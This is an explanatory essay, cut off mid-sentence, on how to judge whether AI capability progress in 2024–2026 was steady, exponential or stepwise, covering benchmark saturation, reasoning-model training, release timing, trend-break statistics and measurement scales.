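# Step changes in AI capability, and whether the gains of 2025 were non-linear

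## The models of 2024 and 2025 and how their progress is tracked

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improved a great deal during 2025, and observers disagree on whether they did so steadily, at an increasing pace or in jumps. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that capabilities were advancing "quickly and steadily". All three lead the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by some 30 countries. Two months later Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, called the year "not incremental" in *AI progress, after 2025*. To judge between these descriptions, one has to know which models they refer to, how developers had changed the way they build them, and what the published scores measure.

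The models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and then produce text or computer code, or take actions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release, so the label soon becomes outdated. OpenAI's o1-preview was a frontier model in September 2024, but OpenAI has since withdrawn it from the service that gives programmers access to its models.

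Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of data through it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses. For most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more of the gains now come from post-training and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

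### Benchmarks and why they wear out

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPQA Diamond consists of doctorate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for the strongest American high school students. The score is normally the percentage of correct answers, so it cannot rise above 100. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better.

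OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, illustrates the effect. It compares three models: GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship; o1-preview; and o1, the stronger model of which o1-preview was an early version. On MMLU they scored 88.0%, 92.3% and 90.8%, so o1-preview ranked above the stronger o1. On AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. Judging by MMLU alone, little changed in the autumn of 2024, but the AIME score rose eightfold from GPT-4o to o1. A very hard test has the opposite fault, because it shows no progress as long as every model scores close to zero.

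Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, worked out a way to put a number on saturation. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error (SE), the size of gap that chance alone could easily produce on a test of that length:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the gaps between the leading models' scores are within the margin of noise. The method counts a test of 10,000 questions as having only 100, so that very large tests do not get a low S through size alone. If the top model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and S is 0.78, which counts as high saturation in the study. If the scores are 60% and 40%, S is practically zero.

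Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more. Among tests less than two years old, 43% counted as saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret had no visible effect on saturation, though only four of the 60 tests were private.

The count of 29 is uncertain. S measures only how tightly the leading models cluster, so it would also be high if five models were stuck at 30%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than half stayed in the same category. The general point does not depend on the exact count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also found that most tests saturate within years, and some within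 months.

Developers respond by moving to harder tests. OpenAI turned to AIME because leading models already did too well on two older sets of mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no published MMLU score by the summer of 2026, although a developer may also leave out a test for reasons of cost or marketing. Each replacement interrupts the series of comparable scores. Few single tests were informative in both 2023 and 2025, so it is hard to tell whether progress was faster in 2025.

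### The change of method in late 2024

The models that made those older tests obsolete came out of a new kind of post-training based on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward signal marks it as better or worse, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely. Developers had already used human preferences as the signal. They now applied the method on a large scale to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests.

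OpenAI kept most of its recipe private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed one four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the experiment at its centre, the company's researchers took a pre-trained model and gave it reasoning problems. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, each consisting of a stretch of written working, or chain of thought, followed by an answer. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, and another, of equal weight, rewarded the required layout. Nobody graded the reasoning. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward, r, with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

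advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 attempts have the right layout and 4 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

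The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its written reasoning grew longer throughout, although the training did not reward length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens (word fragments) to 65,536, and both accuracy and length rose sharply. This jump has a known, mundane cause, which is rarely true of the jumps people report in AI progress generally.

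A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of working before it answers. It uses a great deal of inference compute, which is the computation used to answer questions rather than to train the model. Using more inference compute improves the results. o1 solved 74% of the AIME questions with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

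This complicates measurement, because a model no longer has a single score. OpenAI tested o1 at the maximum setting unless it stated otherwise. A few months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced a model that could answer almost at once or reason at length, and programmers could set how long it reasoned. When a new model outscores an old one, part of the gain may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than a better model.

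The gains were also uneven. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's human testers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. The advances of 2025 were also most striking where answers are easy to verify. Bengio and colleagues reported in their October update that the leading score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, it had risen from about 5% to 25%. Developers achieved this largely without larger training runs, and by October they had used reinforcement learning to train all the major general-purpose models to reason.

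### Agents

Much of the excitement in 2025 was about agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, gives it the goal and a record of what has happened so far, runs the command or web search that the model writes, returns the result, and repeats. When asked to repair a program, a chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. Anthropic's Claude Code, introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, is an agent that works from a programmer's command line.

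A longer chain of steps gives an agent more chances to fail. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues mentions that a single pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task. The scaffolding, meaning the software around the model, can also have more effect over a longer chain, so an agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffolding.

### The releases and the two main yardsticks

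The models below come up most often in arguments about 2025. Their release dates are from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress.

| Release date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
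| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |

GPT-4.5 is the only model here without the new training. Epoch AI ends its series of non-reasoning models with GPT-4.5 and, for simplicity, treats every later model as a reasoning model. Three of the ten releases fall within little more than three weeks at the end of 2025. Release dates are also only a rough guide to when a capability first existed. OpenAI published o1's scores on 12 September 2024 but did not release the full model until December, and a gap of nearly three months is long when trying to identify the quarter in which a trend changed.

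Two measures are meant to track models across this whole period. The first is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. Length here is the time a human expert would need, so it reflects the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

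Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The models of late 2026 are far stronger than any in the table. The best ECI score of 2025 was 155, for GPT-5.2 Pro, the top version of OpenAI's December release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and by August even Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line, scored 157. Time horizons have become harder to measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and since May it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The months before and after 2025 help to show which of the year's apparent changes in pace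 lasted.

Arguments about AI progress in 2024 and 2025 tend to conflate four questions. The first is whether progress sped up in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. The second is whether it sped up again during 2025, which is a separate question because progress could have been fast but steady all year. The third is whether the new training method caused any speed-up, or whether something else that changed at about the same time did. The fourth is why gains that look smooth on a chart can feel sudden to the people who use the models.

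## What counts as a step change and what counts as non-linear

A step change in AI capability is a jump above the level that the earlier trend predicts for that date, so claiming one requires a measure and a trend. People often claim that AI progress has leapt or sped up without saying what changed or by how much. In March 2026, a data leak revealed an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos, and Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson described it as "a step change and the most capable we've built to date". The spokesperson named neither a measure nor a trend. Being the most capable model so far doesn't make it a step change, because each new flagship is also the most capable yet when progress is steady.

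### Five shapes of progress

Suppose a measure of capability has the value y at time t, counted in quarters. The table gives five ways y can grow, each with an invented series. D equals 0 up to the date of a break, T, and 1 after it. In both series with a break, T is 2.

| Shape | Formula | Values from t = 0 to t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady linear growth | y = a + bt | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 |
| Steady exponential growth | y = a(1 + g)ᵗ | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 |
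| Level shift (step change) | y = a + bt + cD | 10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30 |
| Trend break | y = a + bt + h(t − T)D | 10, 12, 14, 19, 24, 29 |
| Continuous acceleration (hyperbolic) | y = k / (t₀ − t) | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every quarter, here 2 points. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every quarter, here 1.2, so the series doubles every 3.8 quarters. On a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 100 to 200, exponential growth is a straight line.

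A level shift raises the series once, by 10 points in the example, and then the old rate resumes. A trend break changes the rate itself, from 2 points a quarter to 5 in the example, and can occur with or without a jump in level. The two lead to very different forecasts. After the level shift, the series stays five quarters ahead of the old trend. After the trend break, it is 4.5 quarters ahead at t = 5 and 12 quarters ahead at t = 10.

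Under continuous acceleration, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In the hyperbolic series it climbs from 20% a quarter to 100%, and at t = 6 the formula gives infinity. Growth can also be faster than exponential but remain finite at every date. The series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 is an example, a double exponential whose logarithm doubles at every step.

Only the first of the five series is linear on an ordinary scale. "Non-linear" covers the other four, along with every slowdown and collapse, so calling a series non-linear gives very little information about what happened. A steady exponential is non-linear even though its percentage growth rate is constant. The one in the table grows by 20% in both the first quarter and the fifth.

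Whether a trend is called linear or exponential also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential series is straight and the linear one flattens, because its quarterly growth falls from 20% to 11%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits a "linear" trend to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and the same trend is exponential when expressed in hours. An exponential fitted to those logarithms is a double exponential in hours. Two people can therefore describe the same data as linear and exponential only because they are using different scales.

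The shapes are hard to tell apart in a short series. All five examples begin with 10 and 12, and their third values lie between 14 and 15, so a one-point measurement error would hide the difference between a straight line and a curve heading for infinity.

Researchers in public health have a standard tool for separating a jump from a change of rate, because they often need to know whether a new policy altered an existing trend. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, set it out as a single equation, which in the notation of the table is:

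y = a + bt + cD + h(t − T)D + error

The coefficient c is the jump at the break and h is the change in slope. Continuing a + bt past the break gives the values the old trend would have produced.

A single new data point cannot determine both c and h. If 10, 12, 14 is followed by 19, there may have been a step of 3 points, in which case the next value will be 21, or the slope may have risen to 5, in which case it will be 24. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, gives two measurements on each side of the break as the bare minimum. Even with long series, the conclusion can depend on the method. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 published series with six methods. The stretches of data before and after the break had a median length of 16 points, yet the methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to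 25% of comparisons, depending on which two were compared. The methods differ mainly in how they treat autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring points to resemble each other. Ordinary regression does not account for it, so its margins of error can be too small.

### The size of a jump

A jump of 10 points is enormous if the measure had been rising by 1 point a decade and trivial if it had been rising by 1 point a day. Dividing by the earlier rate turns the jump into a length of time. The research group AI Impacts used this approach in a study of 38 trends in the history of technology, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. It wanted to know how often technology leaps, as a guide to whether AI might. For each new record its researchers calculated:

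jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier rate per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

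For an exponential trend, the same idea works with doublings. Suppose a measure doubles every 7 months, and a model released 3 months after the last record scores four times as high. That is two doublings, which would take 14 months at the trend rate, so the jump is 14 minus 3, or 11 months.

The size of a jump depends on which trend the analyst assumes. Take the yearly values 4, 8 and 32. If the earlier growth was linear, at 4 a year, the last gain of 24 equals six years of progress in one year, which is a jump of five years. If the earlier growth was a yearly doubling, the same gain equals two years of progress, which is a jump of one year.

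AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher also judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend, since a sparse or noisy series will sometimes overshoot by chance. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are at best an upper bound on how common jumps are.

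Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a step change. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

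The size of a jump can depend on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of the earlier trend, using Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for that trend and assuming linear or exponential growth. But the warships' size had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a bigger one, so a hyperbola that has fitted well so far can be a poor guide to later growth.

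Progress also sped up after some of the jumps. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conduction without electrical resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a step change in AI would be some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

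Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. A ten-year threshold is of little use for today's models. Epoch AI's data for its capabilities index start in March 2022, so any jump in them can be compared with less than five years of earlier progress. Months are the sensible unit for language models, and a jump of several months can be large when a measure doubles in less than a year.

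### Gaps, surprises and thresholds

A long wait between releases can make ordinary progress look like a leap. Suppose the linear series reaches 14 at t = 2 and nothing new appears until t = 6, when a model scores 22. The gain is four times the usual one, but 22 is still on the old line. AI Impacts therefore subtracts the time that has passed, so a century of expected progress that arrives all at once after a century of none does not count as a jump.

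Surprise is a poor guide too, because it depends on what people expected. Anyone who assumes linear growth will be repeatedly surprised by a steady exponential. And a real jump can be predictable. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, tested in 1957, cut the time needed to deliver a military payload between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a gain equal to roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen that delivery speed would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

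Gradual progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold of usefulness. After 1903 aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could cover about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners, so the crossing record jumped without a jump in the speed of aeroplanes. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had enough range. Users could see a similar jump when an AI model becomes just reliable enough to do a job unsupervised.

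An important invention doesn't have to produce a jump. AI Impacts found no such jump in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. Penicillin seems to have been not much more effective than the previous drug, but far less unpleasant to take.

### Held-back models and small updates

Charts of AI progress date each model by its release, and developers choose when to release. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by 1 point a month. The laboratory releases a model that scores 100, then weaker versions of its current work that score 101 after three months and 102 after six. After nine months it releases its best model, which scores 109. Public scores had been rising by a third of a point a month, so the last gain of 7 points counts as 21 months of progress in three, a jump of 18 months, even though the laboratory's internal progress stayed at 1 point a month.

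The jump is real for people who can only use published models, but it misleads anyone trying to judge how fast research is moving. A claim of a step change should therefore specify whether it is about the best model available to the public or the best model in existence.

Anthropic had finished training Mythos by late March 2026. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies but withheld it from the public because the model was good at finding security weaknesses. Nine days later it put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale and conceded that this model was weaker than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The public got its first Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on 9 June (Fortune, 2026). The date of this advance is therefore March, April or June, depending on whether one goes by training, announcement or general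 release.

A laboratory can also hide a real jump by releasing it in small steps. If a breakthrough is worth 10 points on the same trend of 1 point a month, releasing the whole gain in one model after ten weeks produces a jump of 7.7 months. Releasing a 1-point update every week instead produces ten jumps of about three weeks each, none of which looks remarkable. Most of them would not count as jumps at all under AI Impacts' rules, because its researchers generally start a new, faster trend at the third point. The public has the same model by the tenth week either way, so comparing the level on fixed dates with the level expected from the old trend gives 7.7 months in both cases.

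More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a laboratory gains 1 point a month and releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old, so the public record trails the laboratory's progress by an average of 3 points. With monthly releases, it trails by half a point. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases therefore raises the average record by 2.5 points without any improvement in research. Epoch AI corrects for this in one version of its analysis by drawing a sloping line from each record to the next, instead of keeping the old score flat until the next release. The correction matters for 2025 because several major releases fell close together at the end of the year.

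### Five questions for a claim of a step change

Later tests of Mythos Preview make it possible to put the checks that Anthropic's original statement left out.

1. Which measure? Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to exploit a known software flaw from the ability to find one. On an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, Mythos Preview was well above trend. For finding flaws the evidence is weaker. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million worth of model use to the search, so more spending may explain much of the rise.

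2. Which scale? Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, on which steady progress means the same number of points every year. A jump in points is a jump in capability only if equal numbers of points stand for equal gains, and that is open to dispute.

3. Which earlier trend? A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the model, quotes Anthropic's fit: a straight line through eight of its own models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and rising by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic also tried splitting the series at three different models and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split.

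4. How large? Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at the old rate. The "over eight months" of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* come from multiplying the two months since Opus 4.6 by the highest slope ratio. Subtracting those two months, as AI Impacts would, leaves a jump of between six and seven. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index the model was about seven months ahead.

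5. How certain? Epoch AI's 90% interval for the seven months runs from 3 to 13. Anthropic's margin of error was also wide, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly, and the company did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old line, which fits a one-time jump better than a lasting change of pace. It is weak evidence, since Anthropic released it just nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, probably too soon for the stronger model to have helped much in building it. Charts that include only record-breaking models leave Opus 4.7 out altogether.

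## Whether AI capability has a scale on which a rate can be read

A rate of progress is a difference divided by a length of time, so it is meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. Places in a race give only the order of the finishers. The winner may finish a minute ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up only a second ahead of the next. Claims that capability grows exponentially, or that one model is twice as capable as another, also require a scale with a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

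Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI capability has no scale on which a rate can be read. Claims that AI is speeding up, hitting a wall or taking a big leap compare the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale, where equal distances represent equal gains. Lewis contends that existing measures do little more than rank the models. If so, stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another gives an equally valid scale, provided the ranking stays the same. But this changes the shape of the curve, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale.

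Most of the post argues that existing measures can only rank AI systems. To measure the gaps between systems, a score would have to be proportional to the ability it tests, and that ability would have to be proportional to whatever people care about. Both conditions hold for sprinters. Someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, faster players are better, other things being equal, but ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed. A loose link like this is enough to rank people but not to measure the gaps between them. Similarly, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not 50% better.

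### Percentages and their ceiling

Percentage scores on a single test are the easiest measure to misread, because they barely move near 0% and near 100%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes predictions of an imminent superintelligence, partly by arguing that returns to research are diminishing. It compares annual research spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with annual gains on MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But o1-preview had already scored 92.3% in September 2024, which left fewer than 8 points to gain, however fast the models improved. On FrontierMath, which had plenty of room left, the leading score rose by about 15 points between January and October 2025. Returns to research may well be diminishing, but MMLU gains would have shrunk even if they were not.

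A jump in a percentage score is also ambiguous. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same theme, uses FrontierMath as its example. The test has 300 problems, so a rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The model may have become better at mathematics in general through a new training method, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. Even the ranking of models is sometimes uncertain, since some solve fewer of the easier problems than another model but more of the hardest.

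### The logistic test model

Psychologists who measure human abilities have a method for getting past floors and ceilings, known as item response theory. They estimate a hidden ability from results on questions of different difficulty, instead of averaging percentages. Ho and colleagues adapted the idea to AI benchmarks, and their equation underlies the ECI:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

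C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α its discrimination, which is how sharply the score rises as capability rises. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. With α = 1, the other scores are:

| C − D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
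| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A model that scores 88% is therefore 3 units more capable than one that scores 27%. A gain from 50% to 73% is one unit, and so is a gain from 88% to 95%, although the first is 23 points and the second is 7. On a test with α = 2, one unit takes the score from 50% to 88%.

On this scale, a small MMLU gain in points can represent more progress in capability than a larger one. With invented starting scores, a rise of 16.1 points from 50% is worth 0.67 units, while a rise of 3.6 points from 94% is worth 0.95.

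Researchers find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce a large table of scores. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. GPT-5, for example, has a C of about 2.6 in the paper by Ho and colleagues and scores 150 on the published index. This difference in scale is harmless, because the larger of two gaps is larger on both scales, just as it is for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

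The equal units are a bigger problem, because they come from the curve, which the researchers chose. Write A for exp(C) and B for exp(D). The equation then becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

and it predicts exactly the same scores. But whenever C rises by 1, A multiplies by 2.7. If C climbs in a straight line, A grows exponentially, and no benchmark result could ever show which of the two is the true capability. Chess has the same pair of scales. On the familiar Elo scale, a fixed gap in rating gives a fixed chance of winning. On the Bradley–Terry scale, from which Elo derives, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.

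The curve doesn't have to be logistic either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted their data about equally well. Its R² (the share of the variation in scores that a model explains) was 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve. On the straight line, the step from 50% to 73% is more than three times as large as the step from 88% to 95%.

The choice between these two curves probably matters little in practice, because a model near the ceiling of one test is in the middle range of a harder one. Lewis accepts that replacing one common curve with another would leave the broad course of the index much the same. The assumption that all benchmarks share one shape of curve, and differ only in position and steepness, is more doubtful. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in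 the same way. If the shape can vary, an apparent acceleration may come from the models or from curves that gradually change shape as the tests get harder, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

### The same progress as a straight line and as an exponential

METR's time horizons rest on almost the same equation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as

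chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope fitted separately for each model. Log h represents capability and log t represents difficulty, so capability rises steadily when the horizon grows by the same factor in each equal period of time.

The two measures do line up in this way. For the models that had both, Ho and colleagues found that the best conversion, with h in minutes, was

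h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the horizon. Every half unit of C multiplies h by 6.3:

| Capability, C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, h | 2.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes | 11 hours |

If models reach each of these levels a year after the previous one, a chart of C is a straight line and a chart of h in hours is an exponential curve. When the published index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A chart of the index therefore suggests steady improvement and a chart of the time horizon suggests rapid acceleration, though both largely show the same models improving at the same speed.

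Lewis argues that the exponential picture leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that about a new version of an existing model. Lewis calculates that, on the same assumption, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the units of Ho and colleagues, it was about 1.6 times as large, and many users thought it was the smaller of the two.

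The Opus example is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how the horizon is measured. At 80% reliability, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 (431 minutes). A strictly better performance can also produce a lower horizon, because of how the curve is fitted. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its horizon would have been 9 hours rather than 12. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% only at longer tasks.

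The same absurd conclusion follows from any steady exponential, not just from one pair of models, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Going from 8 to 16, for example, adds 8. Anyone who treats hours as proportional to capability must therefore accept that the latest doubling always adds as much capability as the field's whole earlier history.

### Scales that matter in their own right

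People's everyday sense of capability evidently doesn't rise in proportion to hours, but hours may still be worth counting. Employers pay for working time, and a model that completes a four-hour task replaces twice as much labour as one that completes a two-hour task. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* doubts test scores but is less critical of "natural" measures, including time horizons, the profits that agents earn and the amount by which AI speeds up human work. Someone can say that time horizons grew exponentially in 2025 and mean nothing more by "capability", in which case the statement is simply true or false.

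The doubling time of METR's time horizons doesn't change if every task time is wrong by the same factor. For example, if the people METR hires take twice as long as the specialists who would normally do the work, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate is the same. Lewis has a more basic objection, which is that the time people need seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task. If so, time horizons would grow exponentially even if AI gained the same amount of ability every year.

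Working time doesn't convert evenly into usefulness either. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Time horizon and the effect on engineers' speed are both natural scales, but progress has a different shape on each. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

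Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its index as linear. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not be linear in the index. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index uses more, and more varied, data than time horizons do, so it is more likely to be linear if progress is. More tests make the estimate of C more precise, but they give no reason to measure capability by C rather than exp(C). Users' judgments of how impressive each gain is could help decide between the two, but their impressions of GPT-4 and GPT-5 conflicted with the index.

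Lewis's claim that we know only the order is also a little too strong, as Lewis acknowledges in the post, because people can rank some gaps too. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Such judgements rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the 250th power, but leave a wide range of reasonable ones.

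### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about pace do not depend on which scale is used. Let y be a measure of capability that changes over time, and let z = f(y) be the same measure on another scale. Suppose f is smooth and its slope, f′, is always positive, so that better models still get higher numbers.

A jump in y is then also a jump in z. If y jumps from 140 to 150, z jumps from f(140) to a higher value, f(150). The size of the jump in z depends on f, but no smooth change of scale can remove or create a jump.

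At a trend break without a jump, the ratio of the new rate to the old one survives as well. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of z equals f′(y) times the slope of y. Call the slope of y just before the break b₁ and the slope just after it b₂. Since y has the same value on both sides of the break, f′(y) is the same number on both sides and cancels:

slope of z after / slope of z before = f′(y)b₂ / f′(y)b₁ = b₂ / b₁

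Gradual curvature does not survive. Differentiating once more gives

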